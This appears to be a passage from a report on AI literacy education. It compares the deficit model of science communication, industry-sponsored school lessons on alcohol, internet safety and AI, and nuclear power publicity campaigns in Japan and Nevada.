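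These surveys cannot show that knowledge causes support, and Allum and colleagues do not claim that it does. People who already like science may learn more about it, or a good teacher may have given them both their knowledge of science and their liking for it. Experiments provide better evidence, such as those in which researchers teach people about genetic modification and then measure whether their views have changed.

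### Knowledge and polarisation

A correlation near zero might mean that knowledge has no bearing on people's views, or that it goes with opposite views in different groups, which cancel out. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) found the second pattern in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*. They asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10 and to answer science questions and mathematical word problems. People with higher scores were very slightly less worried about climate change, with correlations of −0.05 for science literacy and −0.09 for skill with numbers. If ignorance explained why people were not worried, those with higher scores should have been more worried.

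Kahan and colleagues also asked people about their values. "Hierarchical individualists", who respect traditional authority and dislike interference with business, gave climate change an average risk rating of 3.15. "Egalitarian communitarians", who favour equality and collective action, gave it 7.4. Egalitarians with higher scores on the science and mathematics questions worried a little more about climate change, while individualists with higher scores worried less. The gap between the two groups was therefore widest among the highest scorers. Kahan and colleagues found the same pattern for nuclear power.

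Kahan and colleagues suggest that people gain little from being right about such risks and may lose a lot by disagreeing with their friends. Colleagues could shun a refinery worker in Oklahoma who worries about climate change, or a professor in Boston who calls it a hoax. Neither person's opinion will affect the climate, so each has more reason to agree with colleagues than to be right, and people who are good with evidence are also good at explaining away the inconvenient parts. The researchers offer this as a provisional account that experiments should test. The correlations within each group were small, at 0.08 and −0.12, so most of the disagreement came from people's values and not from how much they knew.

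Greater knowledge tends to go with polarisation on some topics but not others. In *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) used the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, to study six topics. According to a summary from Carnegie Mellon University, where both worked, more educated and knowledgeable people were more divided along political and religious lines over stem cell research, the big bang and evolution, and along political lines over climate change. The study found little sign of this for nanotechnology or genetically modified food. Fischhoff called the correlations troubling and said that he and Drummond could "only speculate" about their causes.

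Trust had a more uniform effect than knowledge. Drummond told PsyPost (2017) that people with more trust in the scientific community were more likely to agree with the scientific consensus on all six topics studied, whether they were liberals or conservatives, religious liberals or fundamentalists. AI was not one of the topics. If AI comes to divide people by party, as climate change has, a course could move students on each side further apart without changing the class's average opinion, and a sponsor who reported only the average would miss the change.

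### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

The deficit model attributes distrust to a lack of knowledge. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), the British sociologist Brian Wynne studied farmers who distrusted experts partly because of what they knew. In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. Government scientists said at first that it would have no effect. On 20 June the government banned farmers there from moving or slaughtering sheep, and promised that the ban would last about three weeks. In late July it made the ban indefinite. About 9,000 British farms came under restriction, according to Nisbet's *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (2026). The last restrictions ended in June 2012, 26 years after the accident.

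The scientists had relied on research into clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants cannot absorb it. The Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile. Grass took it up, sheep ate the grass, and the lambs stayed contaminated long after the scientists expected them to be clean.

Hill farmers could check advice about sheep, though not the soil chemistry behind it. Officials told them to keep their lambs on the cleaner grass in the valleys for a while. The valleys have very little grass, and one farmer said the flocks would turn it into a desert within days. Scientists also fenced sheep into plots to test whether bentonite, a mineral, would bind the caesium. Farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open hills would lose condition in a pen and ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead, then quietly gave up for the reason the farmers had given. One farmer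 said that an official tested a large number of sheep for radiation and failed 13 or 14, then retested those and failed only three.

Many farmers came to suspect that the caesium had come from Sellafield, the nuclear complex on the coast below them. A reactor there had caught fire in 1957, and the authorities had kept much about the accident secret. Scientists replied that they could tell the two sources apart. Caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137, so the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 should be about 10 to 1 in older material from Sellafield and only about 2 to 1 in fresh fallout from Chernobyl. They presented this as conclusive. Later they admitted that only about half of the caesium had come from Chernobyl, and the rest from other sources, including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire. Farmers who blamed Sellafield for all of it were also wrong, but they had been right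 to doubt the scientists' certainty.

When Wynne's team asked farmers why they didn't believe the scientists about the caesium, many answered by talking about 1957, which the interviewers at first took for a change of subject. The farmers could not evaluate isotope ratios, so they judged the claim by the record of the people making it. Wynne argues that this is a rational way to treat information about risk, and that experts are wrong to attribute it to ignorance.

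Nisbet describes how farmers helped teams measure radiation in their sheep and discussed the results with them. The farmers came to trust scientists from a nearby research institute, who lived in the area and were open about what they did not know, but they never regained much trust in the central government. Information was part of what built trust in the scientists, but the farmers had helped to collect it and could ask questions about it.

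A single case that stands out for how badly the officials blundered can't show how often public distrust is this well founded. The farmers also had a lifetime of expertise directly relevant to the problem, and few people know nuclear reactors or language models that well. The case does show that experts who are distrusted should not assume that the public is the side that needs to learn.

### The empirical and normative objections

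Critics of the deficit model often combine an empirical objection with a normative one, and each needs its own evidence. The empirical objection is that knowledge does little to change attitudes, which surveys and experiments can test. The normative objection is that people may rightly ask questions that the lesson does not answer. The Cumbrian farmers, for example, wanted to know who would pay for their losses and why nobody had admitted a mistake, and soil chemistry could not answer either question.

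The normative objection would still hold even if teaching greatly raised support. If a course on embryology persuaded every pupil to support embryo research, that would not settle whether the research was right. Equally, asking a good question does not excuse a false belief. A farmer could have good reason to ask about Sellafield's past and still be wrong about where most of the caesium on his land came from.

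### What survives of the model

The correlation between knowledge and support is small but widespread. In *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024) used a 2018 global survey and found that people who knew more about science had more positive attitudes to it in all but one of 144 countries. Such a regular pattern must have an explanation, even if the explanation is not that knowledge produces approval. Sturgis and Allum (2004) had already argued in *Science in society* that knowledge clearly matters to attitudes, though in a more complex way than the deficit model allows.

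A quiz about antibiotics and electrons is also a weak test of whether information can change minds. In *The Evidence Against the Deficit Model May Not Be What You Think* (2026), Besley and Yeo pointed out that the well-known evidence against the model concerns textbook science. They say there is substantial evidence that well-designed communication, even one-way, affects beliefs and feelings if it covers matters such as a technology's risks and benefits or whether the people in charge deserve trust. Yeo has also criticised the deficit model herself, as a co-author of *The lure of rationality*.

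Their point supports the idea that teaching can change attitudes, but not the idea that it will make them more favourable. In 1990 a television programme revealed that the operators of the reactor that burned in 1957 had been running it with faults that left highly irradiated fuel in the path of the air going up its chimney. This was specific, relevant information about risk, and it gave viewers good reason to trust the industry less. The deficit model predicts more support only if the facts people lack are mostly reassuring. This is doubtful for AI, since Li and colleagues found that many Americans were unaware of chatbot failures that originate with the developer.

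### Why institutions keep it

In 2000, Britain's science minister and the head of the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, called the deficit model "less relevant today" and looked forward to a model of "engagement" with the public. They were writing in the foreword to *Science and the Public*, by the Office of Science and Technology and the Wellcome Trust. When the Royal Society returned to the Bodmer report in 2026, it described a dramatic shift towards two-way dialogue but added that many of the problems from 1985 "still feel relevant today".

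Simis and colleagues give several reasons why the model persists anyway. Scientists learn to change their minds when the evidence changes, and expect other people to do the same. Few of them study communication or social science, and many think of the public as people unlike themselves. When Simis and colleagues asked scientists at an American university what "the public" brought to mind, 18% of the coded comments were negative, including one that "most people are idiots". In the same survey, scientists with a higher opinion of social science were less likely to hold the deficit model. That result is weak, since it concerns one university and one topic, nanotechnology, and only just passed a lenient statistical test. Simis and colleagues propose teaching scientists more social science in the hope that they will come to value it, and acknowledge the irony that this remedy also assumes more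 knowledge will bring more support.

Their fourth reason, that the model suits policymakers, matters most for AI literacy. If the problem is ignorance, governments can address it through existing schools, and politicians who disagree about regulation can still support teaching. Trust and values are much harder to legislate. The LIFT AI Act has the same attractions, since it would work through schools and has sponsors from both parties.

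The bill does not depend on the deficit model, because its stated aims are a skilled workforce and American leadership, and pupils can acquire skills without coming to approve of AI. Policymakers repeat the model when they expect teaching to produce a particular attitude, as the European Commission comes close to doing when it speaks of "future-ready attitudes". They also repeat part of it when developers create a risk and policymakers respond by teaching users to be more careful, because this treats the problem as something the public lacks. One way to find out whether an official holds the model is to ask if she would call a course a failure when pupils did well in a fair test of the facts about AI but ended the year liking it less. If she would, she was counting on knowledge to bring support.

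## What funders' teaching materials include and leave out

Teaching can raise support for a product without containing any false statements if it covers the reassuring facts and omits the rest. Pupils learn more about the product but get a lopsided picture of it. Finding this bias requires comparing what the lessons include with what they could have included. Researchers have done this in detail for school lessons about alcohol, and their work is a useful guide to what to look for in lessons about AI.

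### How a rising score can hide a loss

Suppose a test covers 20 true facts about AI. Ten suit developers, for example that AI has helped to solve famous mathematics problems. The other ten do not, for example that developers have reported misbehaviour by their own agents. Before a course, pupils know an average of five facts of each kind. Afterwards they know an average of nine that suit developers and four that don't. Their average score has risen from 50% to 65%, so the sponsor can truthfully announce a gain of 15 percentage points, even though pupils now know fewer of the facts that don't suit developers.

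Leaving awkward facts out of a course can weaken pupils' knowledge of them, even if nobody contradicts them. Pupils may forget the facts, or may take the omission as a sign that they aren't true. For example, a girl who has heard that AI agents sometimes misbehave, and then takes a whole course on AI safety in which nobody mentions it, could reasonably decide that she had heard wrong.

The average score would hide this loss even on a test that leaned heavily towards the awkward facts. If *p* is the share of questions about facts that suit developers, the pupils' final score is

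0.9*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.4 + 0.5*p*

which is higher than the original 50% whenever *p* is more than 0.2. With only a quarter of the questions on facts that suit developers, the class would still improve, from 50% to 52.5%. Teachers would see the loss only if they scored the two kinds of fact separately.

### Lessons that drinks companies help to pay for

In *Distilling the curriculum*, van Schalkwyk, Petticrew and colleagues (2022) analysed lesson plans, slides, worksheets and teachers' guides collected between 2017 and 2019 from three alcohol education programmes. Diageo, which makes Guinness and Smirnoff, sponsors the Smashed Project, a touring play with accompanying lessons. The Alcohol Education Trust, a British charity that received about a fifth of its funding from corporate partnerships in 2019–20, publishes Talk About Alcohol. Drinkaware, another British charity with industry funding,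 writes lessons for nine- to fourteen-year-olds.

All three programmes attributed under-age drinking mainly to peer pressure and poor choices. In one Smashed lesson, pupils rank the things that influence them, and the suggestions include the weather, the news, friends and Facebook, but not advertising. The researchers found only one reference to advertising in any of the materials, an optional Talk About Alcohol exercise in which pupils could assess an advert at home with their parents. The phrase "responsible drinking" appears 28 times in that programme's 116-page manual.

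Friends do influence teenagers. But a pupil who hears only about friends and willpower will probably conclude that drinking is a problem for her to manage, and will have little reason to think about the companies that price and advertise alcohol. An AI course that teaches user-side risks and leaves out developer-side ones could shift responsibility in the same way.

Accurate numbers can also mislead, depending on how they are presented. Under the heading "reassuring stats", the Talk About Alcohol manual reports that 16% of men and 17% of women aged 16 to 24 said they binge drink, and concludes that an overwhelming majority go out to socialise and not to get drunk. The manual could have used the same figures to tell pupils that about one in six young adults said they binge drink. Another worksheet asks pupils to weigh the good and bad that alcohol does to a community. The harms it lists include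 alcoholism and fights, and the benefits include jobs, bars, "lively city centres" and the makers of glass and bottles.

The programmes covered cancer incompletely. The New Zealand version of Smashed covered cancers of the mouth and throat but not breast or bowel cancer, which are more common, and the British version did not mention cancer at all. An interactive diagram in Talk About Alcohol showed only a male body and left out breast cancer. The programme's manual did include breast cancer but attributed it to excessive drinking. The risk starts to rise at low levels of drinking, so readers of the manual would come away with a false belief, which goes beyond leaving information out.

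An earlier study suggests that these gaps are common in what the alcohol industry publishes. In *How alcohol industry organisations mislead the public about alcohol and cancer*, Petticrew, Maani Hessari and colleagues (2018) examined material from 26 of the 27 drinks companies and industry-funded bodies they identified as giving health information to the public. They judged that 24 of the 26 had left out or misrepresented significant evidence about cancer. Twenty-one gave no information or misleading information about breast cancer, and 22 did so about bowel cancer.

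Some of the statements were false, and others were closer to the truth but still misleading. The Portman Group, which represents British drinks producers, wrote that "the vast majority of cancer types are not associated with alcohol consumption". Most types of cancer are rare, but the few that alcohol causes include two of the most common, so counting types makes the danger look smaller than counting patients would. Drinkwise, an Australian body, pointed out that not all heavy drinkers get cancer, and listed genetics, age and environment among the other causes. This is correct, but it leaves out how much a drinker's own risk would fall if she drank less.

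How many omissions researchers find depends partly on who is looking. Two of Petticrew's team coded the quotations independently, and their agreement score (κ) was 0.4, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Drinkaware, one of the 26 organisations, also objected to the verdict on its website. Larsen, Wallace and colleagues (2018) complained in *Accuracy of alcohol and breast cancer risk information on Drinkaware's website* that the study had ignored much of the site's content and the order and prominence of its information. Larsen worked for Drinkaware. The researchers stood by their findings in *Reply to Comment on Maani Hessari* and said they had already told the charity about further misleading information in its material. Omissions are hard to judge because a fact missing from one page may be on the next, which some readers will never open.

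More importantly, the study of school programmes did not include any lessons written without industry money. Publicly funded lessons might also dwell on peer pressure, since it is easy to turn into a role-play. Van Schalkwyk and colleagues also chose two of the three programmes partly because earlier researchers had criticised them. Their work is good evidence that the materials fit the industry's interests, but weaker evidence that the money caused this, and they did not test what pupils learned.

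### Google's lessons on internet safety

Be Internet Awesome is a closer comparison because Google designed it to teach children about risks that include some Google itself creates. The free course covers internet safety, not AI, and is for children aged about eight to twelve. Google says the core lessons teach them to spot phishing scams, create strong passwords and think about what to share online and with whom.

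In *Google is teaching children how to act online* (2018), a New York Times report republished by bdnews24, critics accept most of this advice but object that children learn to fear hackers and bullies and hear little about companies that collect their data. Kevin Hodgson, a teacher in Massachusetts, praised the tips on passwords. But he thought Google defined privacy too narrowly, as a matter of what users choose to share, when companies also track what users do to show them adverts. He teaches children to change default settings that allow companies to collect as much data as possible.

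In the 2018–19 school year, researchers randomly assigned American schools to teach the course or to wait, and surveyed 1,072 pupils in 14 of the schools before the course and two to three months after it. Pupils who took the course had about twice the odds of knowing what "catfishing" and "digital footprint" meant and of recognising the signs of a safe website. They were also more confident about what to do if someone was mean to them online. But the researchers found no improvement in how pupils protected their privacy, how they treated other people online or how often they asked their parents for help. The trial could have missed modest effects because it was small, the two groups differed at the start, and many of the children were too young to be posting anything.

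The trial's privacy questions were about the children's account settings, who could see their posts and whether it was risky to share a password with a friend. None was about what information companies collect. The researchers matched their questions to the goals of the course, which is a sensible way to find out whether it works but cannot show what it leaves out. A pupil could get full marks without knowing that Google makes money from information about its users.

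Parents who would distrust a Google advert may trust the same message from a teacher or a parents' association. Google was a national sponsor of the National Parent Teacher Association, which ran workshops with the company alongside the course. The association's president said that it did not endorse any commercial product and that Google had deep technical knowledge to offer. An assistant principal who praised the course in the 2018 article also worked for ConnectSafely, a nonprofit that Google helped to fund, and said that Google had paid her travel costs to speak at events. Both of them may have sincerely thought the lessons were good, but parents would still want to know about the money before deciding how much weight to give their opinions.

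In 2018 Google also sponsored the International Society for Technology in Education (ISTE), whose standards many American schools use. ISTE (2026) has since awarded the course its seal of approval. The seal's listed criteria include teaching methods, ease of use and fit with ISTE's own standards, but none is about whether a course leaves out the conduct of the company that made it. A course could therefore deserve the seal and still have the gap that Hodgson described. Other industries reach schools in similar ways. According to *Youth washing as a corporate social responsibility tactic of health-harming industries*, companies often fund classroom programmes through charities and front groups, and the oil and gas producer Woodside Energy has trained volunteers to help deliver Earth science lessons in Western Australia.

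### OpenAI's blueprint for teenagers

OpenAI's *A Strong and Safe Start with AI* (2025) sets out what the company thinks American teenagers should learn about AI. It is a 12-page list of proposals for schools, families and policymakers, so it is better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than of what any lesson contains. OpenAI wants pupils to "critically interpret AI outputs, deploy AI effectively, and mitigate risks", which is very close to the definition of AI literacy in the LIFT AI Act, a bill the company supports.

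OpenAI assumes throughout that schools will adopt AI. It wants courses that help pupils "understand and embrace technological change", and it asks officials to simplify purchasing so that schools can get AI tools faster. Teachers would set the pace and decide "how and when to use AI", but apparently not whether to use it at all. They would still have some choice, because OpenAI also wants trainee teachers to learn which tasks they should not automate. *Time for a Pause* (Williamson, Molnar and Boninger, 2024) argues that schools are under "tremendous pressure to accept AI as an inevitable upgrade" and recommends that they stop adopting it until there is proper public oversight. A forecast that most workplaces will use AI may well be correct, but that doesn't mean a particular school has to buy a chatbot. Pupils who hear only the forecast may never consider whether their school needs one.

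OpenAI also proposes to train parents, teachers and librarians as volunteer "AI Ambassadors", who would give demonstrations at school open days and become "trusted resources for their peers". A librarian may well explain parental controls better than a company could. But her neighbours would be trusting her judgement, and if a developer had trained her, she might not know what the training left out.

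Companies have a stronger legal reason to tell investors about AI's risks than to tell pupils. Public companies in the United States must list the most significant risks to their business in an annual filing, and they can face lawsuits or penalties if the filing is false or incomplete. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, 2025) searched more than 30,000 of these filings and found that 43% of companies named an AI risk for 2024, up from 4% for 2020. Most of the risks were legal or competitive, such as new regulation or a rival with a better product, and many descriptions were vague. Some companies also named dangers that matter to the wider public, including cyberattacks and fraud.

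The table compares OpenAI's proposals for teenagers with risks that OpenAI itself, other companies or independent experts have named.

| Risk | Who has named it | In OpenAI's blueprint? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | Most of Pew's experts | Present: pupils compare AI summaries with primary sources |
| Biased decisions | Most of Pew's experts | Present: a civics lesson on algorithmic bias |
| Misuse of pupils' data | Williamson and colleagues | Present: clear rules on how schools and companies use it |
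| Relying on AI instead of learning | The Delphi panel, as overreliance | Present: AI should support learning, not replace it |
| Biological and chemical weapons | OpenAI, in its risk framework | Absent |
| AI agents that misbehave | OpenAI, in its 2026 incident reports | Absent |
| Cyberattacks and fraud | Companies' filings to investors | Absent |
| Fewer jobs | Many of Pew's experts | Absent: AI "will create jobs we cannot yet imagine" |
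| Power concentrated in a few companies | Williamson and colleagues | Absent |

Pupils, parents or schools can do something about all four risks included, while the five left out depend mostly on developers and governments. The alcohol lessons divide risks in much the same way, although OpenAI accepts some duties of its own. It promises default safeguards for users aged 13 to 17 and writes that AI companies must make pupils' privacy a top priority. OpenAI could not have included its October 2026 incident reports in a document from November 2025, but it already knew about the weapons risk, having raised its own rating for it that year.

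One document doesn't represent the whole industry, and Google, Microsoft and Anthropic may make different choices in their own courses. Teachers could also fill some of the gaps. OpenAI proposes an advanced course on AI that would end with a project, an ethical reflection and an analysis of societal impacts. A pupil could write about any of the missing risks in that analysis if her teacher had heard of them.

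### What a short course can fairly leave out

Any course has to leave out most of its subject, so an omission is not in itself a sign of bias. A half-day workshop on lesson planning, for example, need not cover biological weapons. There is also no agreed syllabus to compare a course with. Gu and Ericson (2025), in *AI Literacy in K-12 and Higher Education*, reviewed 124 studies and found the term "AI literacy" applied both to kindergarten children playing with social robots and to undergraduates practising prompts.

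Whether the omissions favor the sponsor is more revealing than how many there are. Suppose a course has time for five of ten topics, and five of the ten would embarrass the sponsor. If the writers chose at random, the chance of leaving out all five embarrassing topics would be 1 in 252. Real writers choose topics for good reasons, such as the pupils' age, so a lopsided selection does not prove that the sponsor interfered, but someone should be able to explain it.

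For young children, the reason is often that they need advice they can use, such as how to choose a better password, and they have no power to regulate Google. This is a good reason to teach passwords first, but it doesn't justify leaving out data collection, because Hodgson's exercise with default settings is just as practical. In the trial of Be Internet Awesome, children's confidence also rose while their habits stayed the same, which gives some reason to doubt how much they use the advice they get. If teaching users to be careful changes little, companies and regulators have to provide more of the protection, and pupils would benefit from knowing that.

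The argument is weaker for teenagers, who will soon be voters and workers. Jobs are within the scope of OpenAI's blueprint, which has a whole section on careers. It tells schools that junior programmers will move from coding to more creative work, but does not mention that there might be fewer of them. A 16-year-old choosing what to study needs to know about both possibilities, even if nobody can tell her which is more likely.

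*AI Literacy Initiatives and the Circulation of Power* borrows the researcher Deborah Brandt's idea of a "literacy sponsor", someone who teaches or supports a kind of literacy and benefits from doing so. It proposes questions for anyone considering a programme, including who benefits most from it and whose views it leaves out. The answers can reveal a conflict of interest, but they do not show whether the lesson is accurate. A teacher would also have to look up what the sponsor tells investors and regulators and check how much of it appears in the lesson.

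### When warnings suit the company

Developers publicise some of the worst risks of their products, which counts against the idea that they simply hide bad news. Some critics reply that this publicity can also benefit developers. Williamson and colleagues recall that in the spring of 2023 leading figures in technology warned of "profound risks to society and humanity" and called for a pause, while Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon raced to build AI into their products and to fend off regulation. They think the dramatic predictions, along with marketing and uncritical reporting, distracted people from more immediate dangers, which for schools are surveillance, bias and growing private control over what children learn.

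A warning that AI might end civilisation could help a company's sales by implying that AI is extraordinarily powerful, and it can make the company seem more responsible than its rivals. Such warnings could also take up class time needed for other topics. If a teacher spends her one AI lesson on runaway superintelligence, she won't have time to cover what a chatbot company does with her pupils' homework.

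Companies warned about AI while racing to sell it, which is evidence that they were inconsistent, but not that their warnings were insincere or distracted people from other risks. People can worry about two things at once. Researchers could test the distraction claim by having one group read a text about catastrophe, then comparing its concern about surveillance with that of a group that had not read it. Warnings may also hurt a company if they lead to stricter laws or frighten off customers. The Delphi panel's experts took the danger seriously too, so developers did not invent it for publicity.

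Critics also risk making their suspicion impossible to disprove. If a developer serves itself both by leaving loss of control out of a lesson and by including it, its motives don't help in judging the lesson. It makes more sense to check whether the warning is true and whether pupils also learn about risks that the developer would find awkward. For example, a company could give a well-founded talk on the dangers of superintelligence without mentioning how it uses its customers' data, which would leave pupils more afraid of AI in general but no better able to question that company.

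## Nuclear power outreach and public trust

The trial of Google's internet safety course followed pupils for only two to three months, which is too short to show what happens over time to beliefs that an industry encourages. Nuclear companies and the governments that support them have promoted nuclear power to the public since the 1950s, and historians and pollsters have followed some of these efforts for years afterwards. Exhibitions in Japan seem to have made visitors more favourable to nuclear power, while an advertising campaign in Nevada failed. Publicity about reactor safety continued in Japan until the 2011 Fukushima accident proved some of it wrong.

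Pollsters mostly asked people whether they supported nuclear power, and rarely tested whether they could tell true claims about it from false ones. Any judgement about accuracy therefore has to rest on what the campaigners told people and what happened later.

### Atoms for Peace in Japan

In December 1953 President Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace, an American programme to promote civilian uses of nuclear energy. Less than three months later, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. Within about a year 32 million people, a third of Japan's population, had signed petitions against hydrogen bombs, according to Kuznick (2011). American officials wanted to calm this anger, and some also wanted to make nuclear weapons more acceptable to the public. A Defense Department consultant had argued that people would accept the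 atomic bomb "far more readily" if atomic energy was also put to constructive use.

One result was a touring exhibition on the peaceful atom, which opened in Tokyo in November 1955 and visited ten other places by August 1957. Bruno calculates in *L'exposition sur les usages pacifiques de l'énergie atomique (1955-1957)* that more than two million people saw it, about one in every 45 Japanese. The United States Information Service partnered with at least one popular newspaper at every stop, which made the exhibition more credible and guaranteed friendly coverage. Its partner in Tokyo was the Yomiuri Shimbun, whose owner, Matsutaro Shoriki, soon became the first head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission. The CIA had encouraged his interest in atomic energy. In the memo *PODAM/Japanese Public Opinion Regarding Atomic Energy* (1955), where PODAM is the CIA's code name for Shoriki, an officer reported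 that the agency had stepped in several times to keep the partnership together. The officer counted the exhibition as a success against Communist propaganda.

It is less clear who paid. One of Shoriki's aides wrote in his memoirs that the United States had paid for everything, a claim Bruno finds hard to verify. *The Coming of a Second Sun* (Zwigenberg, 2012) reports that the Americans and the Yomiuri paid only part of the cost in Hiroshima, and that local sponsors worried about losing money. Visitors in Tokyo paid up to 50 yen, a low price that suggests the organisers cared more about reaching people than about making a profit.

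Visitors saw a full-size model of a research reactor and displays on medicine, farming and transport. They could also use the "magic hands", remote-controlled grippers for handling radioactive material, to write the word "peace" with a brush. The official brochure never mentioned the atomic bomb. In Hiroshima, the city moved more than 2,000 relics of the bombing out of its museum to make room, at the request of the American side, according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Evolution of the Hiroshima Peace Memorial Museum, Part 2*. Ichiro Moritaki, a local campaigner, complained after his visit that nobody had explained what would happen to the waste or what the operators would do if a reactor malfunctioned. Visitors could do nothing about these developer-side risks except ask about them.

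The Americans polled visitors as they arrived and as they left. Four days after the Tokyo exhibition closed, officials there telegraphed the results to the United States Information Agency (1955) as evidence that the exhibition had met its two main aims, overcoming fear of nuclear technology and linking the United States with its peaceful uses. The table gives these results, pooled figures from six of the exhibitions, and the change in national opinion that Kuznick found in a classified American report.

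| Who held the belief | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo visitors who expected to benefit personally in their lifetime | 76% | 87% | United States Information Agency |
| Tokyo visitors who wanted Japan to pursue atomic research on a broad scale | 76% | 85% | United States Information Agency |
| Tokyo visitors who thought the US had made the greatest strides in peaceful uses | 57% | 71% | United States Information Agency |
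| Tokyo visitors who thought the USSR had | 19% | 9% | United States Information Agency |
| Tokyo visitors who thought the US sincerely wanted to share its know-how | 41% | 53% | United States Information Agency |
| Visitors to six exhibitions who expected to benefit personally | 74% | 85% | Bruno |
| Visitors to six exhibitions who worried about military use | 50% | 50% | Bruno |
| All Japanese who equated "atom" with "harmful" (1956 and 1958) | 70% | 30% | Kuznick |

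Visitors clearly left more favourable than they arrived, by around ten points on most questions. How long this lasted is unknown, because the pollsters questioned people at the exit, just after an enthusiastic guided visit of at least an hour and a half. Visitors were also unusual to begin with, since about three-quarters already expected to benefit from atomic energy before they saw the exhibition, compared with only a minority in American surveys of Japan as a whole in 1956. In April of that year, five months into the exhibition's tour, 60% of Japanese thought that nuclear energy would be "more of a curse than a boon to mankind".

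The later fall from 70% to 30% is much larger, and Kuznick credits it partly to the American campaign. The campaign may well have helped, but there is no comparison group that lived through the same years in Japan without it. Time had also passed since the Lucky Dragon incident, and Japan's shortage of fuel gave people another reason to hope for a new source of energy. Zwigenberg has more persuasive evidence from Hiroshima, where campaigners had fought an American congressman's proposal for a local reactor in 1955. After the exhibition the following year, many former opponents accepted nuclear power, and so did the main organisation of atomic bomb survivors. But the survivors also had a political motive, because they were seeking compensation and could not risk alienating conservative politicians who favoured reactors.

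Whether visitors' beliefs became more accurate depends on the belief. Those who expected to benefit in their lifetimes were largely right, since nearly half the Tokyo visitors were students and Japan's reactors were supplying about 30% of its electricity by early 2011. The nuclear-powered planes and trains that newspapers promised during the campaign never came. The answers about the superpowers look more like an effect of the United States hosting the exhibition. In 1954 the Soviet Union had become the first country to feed nuclear electricity into a power grid, yet the share of visitors who thought it was ahead halved. Which country had made the "greatest strides" is a matter of judgement, but an exhibition run by one of the two was a poor basis for judging.

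The Yomiuri promised beforehand that even a complete amateur would leave as a specialist. Afterwards it announced that more than 360,000 people now had the "knowledge and convictions" about atomic energy that Japan would need. The polls measured people's convictions but did not test their knowledge.

### The Nevada campaign

Nearly forty years later, the American nuclear industry tried to change the minds of people who had not chosen to listen. In 1987 Congress had made Yucca Mountain, a ridge about 100 miles from Las Vegas, the only candidate site for the country's first permanent repository for highly radioactive waste. In the late 1980s, 69.4% of Nevadans said they would vote against the repository, and by March 1991 the figure was 80.2%, according to *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Nuclear Waste* (Slovic, Layman and Flynn, 1991).

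The American Nuclear Energy Council, an industry group, responded with the "Nevada Initiative". Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, an environmental newsletter, described it as a three-year campaign costing $8.7 million. A popular former sportscaster narrated the campaign's television advertisements, which began in October 1991. In one, a train rammed a truck carrying a waste cask to show that the cask would survive. In others, scientists from the Department of Energy, which ran the repository programme, explained that the waste would not explode.

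Stauber and Rampton (1995) report in *Nevada Bets against Nuclear Waste* that a utility executive then leaked the campaign's internal documents. In them, planners described using advertisements as "air cover", hiring local reporters to put the industry's case to their colleagues, and training government scientists as a "scientific truth response team". Newspapers printed the plan beside earlier testimony from a vice-president of the council that the advertisements were strictly "to inform and educate the public". Two Las Vegas disc jockeys parodied the advertisements on air, and a restaurant mocked the cask tests by putting a tomato through them.

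Three polls asked Nevadans how the advertisements had affected them. In November 1991, three weeks after the advertisements began, fewer than 15% of people who had seen them said they had become more supportive of the repository, 32% said they had become less supportive, and almost half did not believe the advertisements. This poll came before the leak, so the scandal cannot explain the campaign's poor start. In June 1992, 3.3% said the advertisements had increased their trust in the programme, and almost 41% said the advertisements had reduced it. In a later poll, 10% said they were more supportive and almost 30% said they were less supportive, according to the anti-nuclear newsletter WISE News Communique (1994).

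These figures may overstate how much the campaign backfired, because people are not very good at reporting what changed their minds. A woman who had opposed the repository for years might say that an irritating advertisement had made her less supportive, even though she would always have voted against it. In November 1991, 73.8% of Nevadans said they would vote against the repository, almost exactly as many as before the advertisements, and in the 1994 poll 69% opposed it. The campaign failed to win support and probably reduced trust in the industry, but there is little sign that it created many new opponents.

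Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1993), in *The Nevada initiative*, concluded that the initiative's managers misunderstood what the dispute was about, were caught trying to manipulate opinion covertly and, above all, lacked the trust they needed to talk credibly about risk. The evaluators were not neutral. In *A Mountain of Trouble* (2002), a report against the repository, the Nevada Agency for Nuclear Projects thanks Flynn for managing the state's studies and Mertz for administering them. The state's nuclear waste office also commissioned the 1994 poll. But the results point the same way as those of the 1992 survey by researchers at universities in Arizona and Nevada.

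Part of the misunderstanding was about fairness. In a national survey by Slovic and colleagues, 76% of respondents said that a state that produces no nuclear waste should not have to store it, an objection that crash-test films could not answer. Ignorance does not seem to have been the main obstacle either, which counts against the deficit model. For *Word Images as Policy Instruments*, Conary, Soden and Carns surveyed 406 adults in the Las Vegas area in autumn 1991, without funding from anyone connected with the repository. Asked what the word "nuclear" brought to mind, better-educated people were more likely to mention fear, death or undesirable effects, and less-educated people were more likely to say something favourable.

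The industry still had a reasonable scientific case. Most scientists thought the risks of a repository were acceptably small, as Flynn and colleagues acknowledge. In 1990 the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, criticised the Department of Energy for promising levels of safety that nobody could attain. It added that the uncertainties did not necessarily make the risks significant or give the public reason to reject a site. If that was right, Nevadans who ignored the advertisements may have kept some exaggerated fears. Nobody has buried waste at Yucca Mountain, so there is no safety record to show whether those fears were exaggerated.

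The surveys cannot settle it either, because they measured worry more than error. For example, 77.4% of Nevadans agreed that there would be road and rail accidents while the waste was being moved to the site. Slovic and colleagues treated this as a sign of perceived risk, but the belief was also very likely true. Nevada later estimated that the project would need more than 96,000 truck journeys, and some of those trucks would surely crash. A better question would have been how often a crash would break open a cask. People who had watched the train hit the truck might have answered that correctly and still planned to vote no.

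### Why trust is easier to lose than to gain

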